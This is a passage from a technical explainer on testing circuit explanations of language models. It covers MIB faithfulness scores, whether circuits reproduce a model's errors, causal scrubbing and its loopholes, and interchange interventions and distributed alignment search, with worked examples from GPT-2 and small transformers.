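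$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, increases with any departure from the model, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues recommend CMD for explaining a model's full algorithm, including the parts that work against the right answer, because CPR can be misleading for that purpose. A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1. The best IOI result for GPT-2 in the benchmark's 2025 competition was a CPR of 2.43, from circuits that favored the right name far more than the model does.

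The strongest original baseline was EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which estimates each edge's effect from gradients at several points between a clean and a corrupted input. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods in the competition. For IOI on GPT-2, the best entries had a CMD of 0.02, which only matched a slower original baseline that measures each edge's effect exactly. There is more room for improvement on harder tasks, such as difficult school science questions, where the lowest CMD for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 was 0.18. On one multiple-choice task, the strongest entry by CMD scored 0.45, much worse than a simple baseline's 0.09.

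Newer methods have improved on some of these results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the best CMD on three of five Llama 3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) score whole sets of components together, so that backup components don't hide one another's effects. On MIB's public test data, their method had a better CMD than the circuits released for Matryoshka Attribution, another recent method.

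A CMD of 0.03 sounds nearly perfect, but it can coexist with useless small circuits. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing at sizes up to 2% of the edges and everything from 5% upwards. The benchmark's approximation of the integral would give

$$(0.02 - 0.001) \times 1 + (0.05 - 0.02) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.034$$

In GPT-2 small, 2% of the edges is about 640, which is more than some published IOI circuits contain. Vaidyanathan and colleagues object that this weighting counts the step from 1% to 2% of components no more than the step from 50% to 51%. Their alternative score gives small circuits more weight. They also report how much removing the circuit reduces the behavior and the model's performance on other tasks, since a circuit made of general-purpose parts can be faithful on any task.

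### Circuits that don't make the model's mistakes

All these scores average over prompts, and on IOI the model is right nearly every time. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits also reproduce the model's errors. They split the test prompts into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong, and counted how often the circuit gave the model's answer in each group. To match the model on a prompt it gets wrong, the circuit has to give the same wrong answer.

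They tested Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads, along with circuits from three automated methods: ACDC, which removes edges one at a time; EAP-IG; and Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep. All three methods selected circuits to match the model's output distribution, whether or not the model's answer was right. The second task, Docstring, is the Python variable-name task from the previous section.

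| Circuit | Ablation | Faithfulness $f$ | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, manual | Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI, manual | Resampling | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| IOI, ACDC | Mean | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| IOI, EAP-IG | Mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | Mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Docstring, manual | Mean | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
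| Docstring, manual | Resampling | 0.765 | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | Mean | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | Resampling | 0.842 | 66.3% | 66.3% |

Under mean ablation, the IOI circuits match 97.3 to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4 to 41.7% of its errors. Guessing at random between the two names would match half the errors. The circuits do worse because they usually choose the right name when the model chooses the wrong one. This barely affects overall agreement, because GPT-2 small made only 884 errors in 100,000 sentences. The manual circuit still agrees with the model on nearly 99% of the sentences.

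Resampling raises the manual circuit's error agreement to 40.6%, but the circuit may not explain the errors any better. It also loses eight points on the correct answers, and any disturbance that pushes a two-way choice towards random guessing will match more errors by chance.

The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain why circuits match a model's errors less often than its correct answers. On one set of science questions, the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 gave wrong answers to 38% of the prompts used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the edges still matched 80.3% of its correct answers and only 54.4% of its errors. The circuits for this task had a CMD of 0.05, so MIB's score barely reflected the problem. For IOI, Zhang and colleagues repeated the ACDC search with errors making up half the total weight. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers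 fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

A more serious alternative is that the model tends to prefer its wrong answers by small margins, so any small difference between circuit and model could change them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that the model had preferred by a margin within 0.1 logits of the error's. Some gaps shrank or vanished. For Llama 3.1 on the harder science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the paired ones, less than the 54.9% of errors it matched. The manual IOI circuit's gap under mean ablation fell only from 84 points to 80, and every IOI circuit kept a gap of more than 20 points under every ablation. On subtraction, the model made only 56 errors, and the 20 that could be paired were too few to support a strong conclusion.

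Under mean ablation or resampling, the EAP-IG circuit for Docstring matched the model's correct answers no more often than its incorrect ones, but it matched only about two thirds of each. Under optimal ablation, a gap of 30 points in favor of correct answers appeared. The manual Docstring circuit's gap narrowed from 41 points to 8 under resampling, mostly because the circuit got worse at matching correct answers. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if the circuit matches a high share of both correct and incorrect answers.

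To find what the manual IOI circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues then added heads at particular token positions, choosing additions that reproduced the model's errors without losing many correct answers. With 63 additions, error agreement on 26,000 new sentences rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. The extended circuit matched 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers, a net gain of 31 sentences, so overall agreement would barely change. Random additions with the same structure raised error agreement to between 17% and 41%, and biasing the circuit's output towards the wrong name raised it to 20%.

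Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues made the added heads carry information about a "snack" instead of, say, a "bone", the output changed back to the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. This information acts mostly through the S-Inhibition heads, which were already in the original circuit. Feeding the altered signal from these heads to the original circuit's Name Movers produced the wrong name in 120 cases. So the original circuit had the heads that make these mistakes but lacked some of the inputs that cause them.

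### Worst cases and changing samples

Two years earlier, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had also found signs that the object matters. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, they looked for the inputs on which a circuit differs most from its model. For each of three circuits, they paired 1,000 ordinary prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, which supplied the replacement activations, and computed the KL divergence for all million pairs.

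| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The sentences on which the IOI circuit did worst often involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that some heads outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Seven of the ten worst Docstring cases used the same corrupted prompt, and the circuit tended to predict that prompt's variable "file". The Greater-Than circuit did better, giving the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases.

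These numbers come from a harsher test than the usual IOI setup, in which the corrupted sentence differs only in its names. Here it could also have a different place and object, which partly explains why even the average divergence is so high. Li and Janson found a 385-edge IOI circuit with a divergence of 0.22 when only the names changed, but they had optimized it for that test.

Sampling can bound how often a circuit fails badly, but it can't find the worst input. By uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's formula, 1,282 independent samples are enough to bound the 95th percentile of the divergence with 95% confidence. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes about 31,000.

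The circuit itself can change with the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's measured effect varies widely from one input to the next, even when computed exactly. Fast approximations such as edge attribution patching and its successors add further noise, and small changes in the data or settings then produce very different circuits. In one of the competition entries that Arad and colleagues describe, the developers noticed that EAP-IG could score the same edge as helpful on one sample and harmful on another, so they resampled the data many times and discarded edges whose sign kept changing.

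Coarser measurements can be more stable. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads on a simple copying task. The heads ranked almost the same on two separate halves of the data (correlation 0.97). Averages for 144 heads should be more stable than a cutoff in a ranking of some 32,000 edges, many of which have nearly equal scores.

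### Random circuits of equal size

Comparing a circuit with a random one of the same size shows how much of its score comes from size alone. On MIB, random circuits have a CMD of about 0.7. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at any size short of the whole model would get 0.75, so beating random circuits on this benchmark is a very weak test. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) made a similar comparison for seven behaviors in GPT-2 small. The real circuits scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on a scale based on KL divergence, and random ones of the same size scored 0.00. The random extensions of the IOI circuit were a tougher comparison because they started from a circuit that already worked, and some of them recovered a fair share of the errors.

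Huang compared the five most important heads for copying with the same number of random heads from the same layers. Removing any one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.41 nats on average on new data, compared with 0.05 for the random heads. But when Huang subtracted the damage that removing the same heads did to an arithmetic task, the difference from random heads was no longer statistically clear, and it shrank further in a larger run. Huang also found a bug that controls of this kind might not reveal. An existing program zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together, so it removed part of every head's output. Its results were uncorrelated with those of the corrected program, and the two programs' top five heads did not overlap.

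Ablating equal numbers of parts can still disturb a network by very different amounts. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, therefore matched the size of the disturbance. They mean-ablated single blocks of image classifiers, then repeated each change with its components shuffled, so that it had the same size and location but no longer corresponded to what the block had computed. In MambaVision, the shuffled change did almost exactly as much harm as the real ablation. In an ordinary vision transformer, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled change, so the test can detect lost content when there is some. Removing all of MambaVision's blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times the damage of the single removals added together, and far more than shuffled changes of the same size did. The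 blocks therefore did carry content, but the test detected it only when they were removed as a group.

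## Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness scores depend on which parts a circuit contains, not on the descriptions of what those parts do. A researcher could swap the descriptions of the Name Mover Heads and the Duplicate Token Heads, and the IOI circuit would still score 87%. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, proposes a test that does use the descriptions. The researcher writes down what each part computes, and an algorithm then swaps activations between inputs wherever doing so would not hurt performance if the description were true. If performance drops, the description is wrong or incomplete.

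### Two graphs and a correspondence

The behavior to explain is the average of some function $f$ over a dataset $D$. Usually $f$ is the loss, so it includes both the model and the comparison with the correct label. A hypothesis is a triple $(G, I, c)$:

- $G$ is a computational graph for $f$. Researchers may merge, split or duplicate the model's components to make the graph more convenient, as long as its output stays the same on every input in $D$.
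- $I$ is the interpretation, a simpler graph whose nodes compute things that people understand.
- $c$ is the correspondence. It matches each node of $I$ with its own node in $G$, and every connection in $I$ must also exist in $G$.

Any node of $G$ without a partner in $I$ is unimportant according to the hypothesis.

In Redwood's example, an input consists of three numbers $z_1, z_2, z_3$ and a true-or-false label. Nodes A, B and C read the numbers, node D combines their results into an answer, and a final node computes the loss. The hypothesis is that A checks whether $z_1 > 3$, B checks whether $z_2 > 3$, D checks whether at least one of these is true, and node C and $z_3$ don't matter.

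The correspondence implies that A's activation is interchangeable between any two inputs that agree on whether $z_1 > 3$, but it doesn't specify how A encodes "yes" and "no". The algorithm tests only whether the activations are interchangeable in this way.

### One run of the algorithm

Take the input (5, 6, 7) with the label "true". The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards.

1. The loss needs the label, which stays "true", and an activation for D. At least one of the first two numbers exceeds 3, so the algorithm draws a random input for which this also holds, say (2, 9, 1).
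2. D needs activations for A, B and C. In (2, 9, 1) the first number is not above 3 but the second is. The algorithm therefore draws an input for A whose first number is at most 3, say (1, 8, 4), and an input for B whose second number is above 3, say (0, 5, 6). C is unimportant, so any input will do, say (7, 3, 2).
3. Only the first number matters to A, so the algorithm keeps the 1 from (1, 8, 4) and takes the other two numbers from another random input. A might end up running on (1, 2, 9). In the same way, B keeps its 5 and might run on (4, 5, 0).
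4. The model computes D from these three activations, and then the loss.

The first two numbers in the original input both exceed 3, but A has now run on an input whose first number does not. The hypothesis allows this because only D's output affects the later steps, and B alone is enough to make that output "true".

The algorithm repeats the procedure for many starting inputs and averages the results. If the hypothesis is accurate, the scrubbed average should be close to the ordinary average. Each path from input to output can carry a different input, so the number of separate inputs can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

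### Why the method resamples

Redwood Research treats a part of a model as unimportant if the model doesn't rely on how the part's activations relate to the particular input. The model may still rely on those activations having their usual range and variation. Requiring the model to work with any value in that place would be too strict, since a huge number would break almost any network. Resampling directly tests whether the model relies on the relationship to the input, because it keeps the usual activations but breaks that connection.

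Unlike resampling, zero and mean ablation test whether the model would still work with a part frozen. Suppose a model normally uses modules M1 and M2 but learned during training to fall back on M3 whenever M2 is inactive. If a researcher sets M2 to zero, M3 takes over and M2 looks useless. If the researcher resamples M2 instead, the model uses wrong information and its performance drops. Freezing a part can also distort the result in either direction. For example, a regression model might give larger answers when an irrelevant module is fixed at its mean. Mean ablation would then appear to hurt performance on data where the model already guesses too high and improve it where the model guesses too low.

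Li and Janson's objection that resampling inserts false information is weaker for causal scrubbing. If later layers ignore a part, false information in it can't affect the output, so a true hypothesis won't fail for this reason. The objection matters more when a hypothesis is partly wrong, because the score then mixes the effects of missing and misleading information.

Redwood's researchers also proved that their procedure shuffles the inputs as randomly as a hypothesis allows. Each node of the interpretation receives the same joint distribution of incoming values as it would on ordinary data. Among all ways of choosing the inputs that have this property, causal scrubbing gives the greatest entropy, which is a measure of randomness. The proof moves backwards through the interpretation one node at a time. Let $Y$ be the values entering a node, $z$ the value leaving it, and $W$ the values on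 the other branches. Since $Y$ determines $z$,

$$H(Y, W) = H(Y) + H(W, z) - H(z) - \mathrm{MI}(Y; W \mid z)$$

where $H$ is entropy and MI (mutual information) measures how much $Y$ and $W$ reveal about each other once $z$ is known. The distribution property fixes $H(Y)$ and $H(z)$, and the previous step has already made $H(W, z)$ as large as possible. Causal scrubbing chooses $Y$ by looking only at $z$, so the last term is zero and the total can't be any larger.

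### The loss-recovered score

A scrubbed loss means little by itself, so Redwood places it on a scale between two others:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the intact model, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is its loss against shuffled labels. A perfect hypothesis scores 100%, and the hypothesis that the model's output is unrelated to the input scores about 0%. Scores can fall outside this range.

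The choice of baseline can inflate the fraction of loss recovered. A confident model has a much higher loss on shuffled labels than a model that gives every answer equal probability. Suppose a model on a task with two possible answers has a loss of 0.05, and a loss of 5.0 when the labels are shuffled. A scrubbed model that always gives each answer 50% has a loss of 0.693, so it recovers 87% of the loss even though its output doesn't depend on the input.

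$$\frac{5.0 - 0.693}{5.0 - 0.05} = 87\%$$

although none of the model's ability is left. With the 50-50 guess as the baseline, the same result would be 0%.

### Balanced parentheses

Redwood's first experiment used a small transformer, with three layers of two heads each, that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has the same number of opening and closing parentheses and no closing parenthesis comes before its matching opening parenthesis. The model classifies 99.99% of random strings correctly.

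According to the hypothesis, two heads check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and that it starts with an opening one. A third head checks the nesting depth, reading from right to left. The hypothesis also includes claims about where these heads get their information, such as that the count comes from a first-layer head that computes the proportion of parentheses that are open.

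| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Three heads do the checks, without the check on the first parenthesis | 88% |
| Three heads do the checks, with the check on the first parenthesis | 93% |
| Plus the source of the count | 88% |
| Plus the source of the depth check | 84% |
| Plus both sources | 72% |
| *For comparison: the same 26% chance of "balanced" for every string* | *87%* |

The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more specific, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. The full version combines activations from up to 51 strings in a single run. Redwood Research concludes that the explanation is reasonably but not completely accurate, and either misses some pathways or misidentifies some features.

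The last row suggests that conclusion is too favorable. About 26% of the strings are balanced, and a model that always gave that probability would have a loss of 0.573, compared with 1.22 for the full hypothesis. One of the researchers later acknowledged that they should have included this comparison, but argued that the explanation is still meaningful because the scrubbed model remains very confident and incurs a large loss on each mistake. There is some support for this, because the scrubbed model retains information that the loss-recovered score doesn't reflect. With the source of the count included, it has about the same loss as the constant guess, but it classifies 87% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

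A control experiment is more worrying. To check that the first-layer head matters as the source of the count, the researchers replaced its output with its output on a random string, and the score dropped only from 88% to 84%. The correct description of this head therefore scores only four points higher than the claim that the head contributes nothing to the count.

### Induction heads

The second experiment, which *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes in detail, tested the usual account of induction in a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. An attention head compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token to determine where to attend, then copies the *value* from there. In the usual account, the query and value depend only on the tokens themselves, and the key comes from a first-layer head that attends to the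 previous token.

Here, the same model with its two induction heads resampled replaces shuffled labels as the baseline. Resampling the heads raises the loss from 0.160 to 0.213 on tokens where induction tends to help, and the scores are shares of that 0.053 gap. The first three columns of scores come from scrubbing the inputs to the query, the key or the value alone.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
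|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Other first-layer heads also contribute, in the same way whatever the text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. As 2, but with four first-layer heads left unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As 2, but three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
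| 5. As 4, with exceptions for some words and punctuation | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The usual account scores poorly, and scrubbing everything at once exposes this far better than testing one claim at a time. The refinements also show why a higher score isn't always better. Hypothesis 3 scores 91% partly because it leaves the role of four heads unspecified. Hypothesis 4 scores five points lower, but the researchers preferred it because it specifies part of that role.

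These percentages aren't comparable with the ones for parentheses. A score of 35% corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. If shuffling the labels had produced a loss of 5.0 and the researchers had used that as their baseline, the same failed hypothesis would have scored 99%.

### False hypotheses that pass

The easiest way to pass causal scrubbing is to propose a vague hypothesis. As a baseline for the parenthesis experiment, the researchers tested the hypothesis that the model's output indicates whether the string is balanced. This interpretation has only one node, so the algorithm swaps whole outputs between strings with the same label. The average loss doesn't change, so the hypothesis scores 100% even though it doesn't describe the mechanism. Researchers can also rewrite $G$, which allows even emptier explanations. They could replace the model with a lookup table of its outputs, since the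 table gives the same result on every input in the dataset. Redwood never meant the method to exclude such rewrites, so people still have to judge whether a hypothesis explains anything.

Vagueness can be harder to notice when a function has an obvious algorithm. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) gives the example of a node described as "sorts the list". The description fits any sorting method, but a reader may well picture a particular one. One commenter replied, however, that if the interpretation breaks one sorting method into its steps and the model uses another, causal scrubbing will detect the difference.

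The dataset also limits what the test can detect. If two features always occur together in it, they divide the inputs into the same groups, and the test can't tell them apart. Even a strong correlation can hide a mistake. The parenthesis hypothesis that omitted the first-parenthesis check scored 88%, and the omission could not be seen from the score. Some descriptions are also so detailed that only one input in the dataset fits them, such as a text with certain names at certain positions. The algorithm can then only swap the input with itself, so the hypothesis passes without being tested.

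Errors can also cancel in the average. Scheurer and colleagues constructed a model that adds up a list of numbers but always returns 2 too many. The last number in each list is either +1 or −1. Now take the false hypothesis that the model ignores this last number. Scrubbing replaces it with the last number from another list:

- Half the time the number stays the same, and the error is still 2.
- A quarter of the time +1 becomes −1, and the error drops to 0.
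- A quarter of the time −1 becomes +1, and the error rises to 4.

The mean error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. With squared errors, the hypothesis would have failed, because the average would rise from 4 to 6. Scheurer and colleagues expect such cancellation mainly in models that perform poorly, because a model that is always right can't improve on some inputs to make up for getting worse on others. They recommend checking the loss on individual inputs, which Redwood's researchers told them they had begun to do.

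Causal scrubbing did well in another of their tests. They built a graph that adds four digits in a fixed order and tested each of the 24 possible orders as a hypothesis. Orders equivalent to the true one had a loss of about zero, and the loss grew as the order became more wrong.

A hypothesis can even make the model look better than it is. Redwood's researchers imagine a model that must guess the last bit of a scrambled number because it cannot compute it. On easy questions, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard questions, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" earns nothing. The model guesses on easy questions and abstains on hard ones, averaging 0.25 points if the two kinds are equally common.

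Suppose someone claims that the model outputs its guess on easy questions and the correct answer on hard ones. For each hard question, the algorithm looks for other questions that match under this claim. Half of these are easy questions on which the model guesses the bit that the hard question needs. The scrubbed model therefore answers half of the hard questions correctly and abstains on the rest, and its average rises to about 2.6 points. The knowledge of the correct answers comes from the hypothesis, which the algorithm uses to choose the swaps. A gain like this would look suspicious by itself, but it could hide the damage caused by a real omission elsewhere.

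In the parenthesis experiment, the researchers made their account of the depth check more specific by sampling several contributions at each position separately. The score rose from 77% to 84%, although a more specific claim should not score higher. They concluded that the improvement was spurious, because mixing signals from different strings had obscured evidence that a string was unbalanced.

The researchers propose letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis. If an addition changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something that matters. In the parenthesis case, the adversary would insist on sampling the contributions together, and the score would fall back to 77%. The researchers had not worked out what to do when the adversary wants to rewrite the model's graph in a way incompatible with the original hypothesis.

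A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls* suggested a simpler change: comparing the scrubbed model's outputs with the original's, for example by KL divergence, instead of comparing their average losses. One of the method's authors objected that an explanation of why a model does well shouldn't have to reproduce random interference inside the model. The commenter answered that a mechanism that looks like noise on one dataset may determine the outcome on another. The IOI circuit supports the commenter's point, since the inputs that Zhang and colleagues found missing from it barely affect the average but explain many of the model's errors.

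Other tests have different blind spots. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, compared three approaches and found that each accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. One difference is that causal scrubbing never compares the model's output with the interpretation's output. In the example with the three numbers, the interpretation could report "false" whenever it should report "true" and vice versa. It would still sort the inputs into the same two groups, so its score would not change. (Causal abstraction, the subject of the next section, does make the comparison, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat causal scrubbing as a case of it.)

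### A standard that few explanations meet

Despite these loopholes, critics usually complain that causal scrubbing is too strict. One early commenter worried that its standard for a legitimate circuit was too high. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, answered that almost any claim about a model's internal structure implies that certain swaps are harmless, and that it is hard to see how the claim could be true if they aren't. He also regretted presenting the method as a test of hypotheses, because it computes one strong prediction of a hypothesis, and false hypotheses sometimes make true predictions.

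This answer works for exact claims, but nobody has an exact claim about a real language model, and a middling score is much harder to interpret. Shlegeris admitted a few months after publication that he didn't know what the numbers meant. In a later review he called the main result negative, since the method showed that existing explanations were worse than people thought. The result helped persuade Redwood to give up interpretability research. He suspected that few others had adopted the method because it is a nuisance to implement and makes explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that researchers had used it with some success on small models, including networks that do modular arithmetic.

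*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at OpenAI to get cleaner circuits by training small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron is connected to only a few others, which should make its role easier to read. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could choose between two possible next tokens with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right one. They mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, using averages over the training data.

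The resulting circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer with the same overall loss. One of them, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects the opening mark and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Removing circuits like this one from their models severely damages performance on the tasks.

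Another circuit gives better evidence that the descriptions are right. It determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list as if it were flat. The intact model made this error, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability.

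Even so, Gao and colleagues state that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, and that some variant of it will be necessary for full confidence. They break the standard into two conditions. The first is that activations with the same supposed meaning should be interchangeable. To test this, they allowed each node in a circuit only two values, which worked for some tasks but not for others. A node can fail this test for a good reason, such as having to distinguish three levels of nesting. The second is that setting an irrelevant node to any value it takes in training should not disrupt the behavior. Mean ablation tests only the average value, and the full condition was much harder to meet in early experiments.

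Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation by arguing that an unusual activation matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and that it should then hurt performance more often than help it. This is plausible, but it doesn't cover a model that relies on variation in a node, such as the one that uses M3 when M2 is inactive. They check for such cases by removing the circuit from the model. This shows that the circuit is necessary, but the model may still depend on variation in nodes outside it.

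They also point out that mean ablation finds more complete circuits than swapping activations between two matched prompts. If both prompts use the same variable name, for instance, the swap can't reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name. This is a good argument against matched prompts but not against causal scrubbing, which replaces irrelevant activations with those from any input in the dataset.

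## Interchange interventions and the problem of several passing explanations

Causal scrubbing tests whether activations with the same supposed meaning are interchangeable, but it doesn't check whether the hypothesized algorithm gives the same outputs as the model. Causal abstraction adds that check, requiring the outputs to match both on ordinary inputs and after someone changes a variable partway through the computation.

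Geiger and colleagues define this for an algorithm $H$ and a network $N$. An *alignment* gives each variable of $H$ its own group of parts in $N$ and may leave other parts unassigned. A function $\tau$ translates the activations of each group into a value of the matching variable. $H$ is a causal abstraction of $N$ if, for every intervention $i$ that the alignment covers,

$$\tau(N_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

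where $N_i$ is the network's state after the intervention and $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm's state after the corresponding one. Changing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then changing the algorithm.

Researchers rarely know which activations represent a value such as "9", so they copy them from another run. An *interchange intervention* runs the network on a base input but replaces the activations of one group of parts with those from a run on a source input. The researcher makes the corresponding substitution in the algorithm and checks whether its final answer matches the network's. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of substitutions for which the answers match.

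### A network that adds three numbers

In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, a network adds three numbers without error. A researcher suspects that it first computes $S = x_1 + x_2$ and then adds $x_3$, and that a hidden unit called L3 holds $S$.

1. On the base input [1, 3, 5], the algorithm has $S = 4$ and answers 9.
2. On the source input [4, 5, 6], it has $S = 9$ and answers 15.
3. With the source's $S$ in the base run, the algorithm answers 9 + 5 = 14.
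4. The researcher runs the network on [1, 3, 5] with L3's activation from [4, 5, 6]. If the network also outputs 14, the hypothesis has passed one test.

Other hypotheses about L3 predict other outputs:

| What L3 supplies | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 14 |
| $x_2 + x_3$ | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| $x_1$ alone | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
| The total | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

Ablating L3 would damage the network in all of the first four cases, so it would show that the network depends on L3 but not which quantity L3 supplies.

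The swap has to be informative. With [2, 2, 9] as the source, $S$ is 4 in both runs, so the algorithm predicts no change, and a unit that does nothing would pass the test.

Even an explanation with perfect IIA can be misleading. Suppose one unit holds $x_1$, another holds $x_2$, and the network adds all three numbers only at the output. If a researcher treats the two units as one group and reads their sum as $S$, every swap works, since 4 + 5 + 5 is also 14. By the definition above, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of this network, because $\tau$ may discard detail. But most people who read that the network "first computes $x_1 + x_2$" would imagine a step that it never performs. To discover this, the researcher has to test whether parts of the group have meanings of their own.

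IIA is still much stricter than a test of behavior. If base and source are always the same input, it reduces to ordinary accuracy, and the Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can have perfect accuracy and imperfect IIA. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand with perfect IIA. It takes four shapes and decides whether the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal. With three possible shapes, there are only 81 inputs, so it is feasible to test all 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources.

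### Searching for the place where a variable is stored

In a trained network, a variable may not have units of its own. It may instead be a direction in activation space to which hundreds of neurons contribute. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for such directions. It rotates the activation vector into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates between base and source, and rotates the result back. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, the new activation is

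$$h_{\text{base}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v$$

Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs after the swap match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. In the original version, the researcher chooses how many coordinates to swap, while a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns that number too.

The first experiments found perfect alignments for two variables, one recording whether two things are equal and the other whether one word's meaning entails another's. The equality variable could not be broken down further, but the entailment variable consisted of separate representations of the two words, much like the two units that hold $x_1$ and $x_2$.

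DAS also adds a risk because it searches for whatever swap has the desired effect, whereas swapping a whole component measures an effect that is already there.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how the search can go wrong in a network with one input $x$ and three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

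The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

Now take 1 as the base and 5 as the source. Swapping $h_3$ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Swapping along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves $h_3$ unchanged and gives $h = (3, 2, 1)$, but the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the first unit differs between the two inputs, and the swap adds half of that difference to the second unit, which never varies in normal operation.

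Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used DAS to look for the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers, which encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. They searched once in the residual stream and once inside an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. A successful swap removes more than 100% of the logit difference, so the model prefers the wrong name.

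| What the researchers swapped | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the layer's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction that most shifts the Name Movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |

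Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot influence the output by itself eliminates most of the direction's effect. Such parts are easy to find because the layer compresses 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the activation dimensions have no effect on its output.

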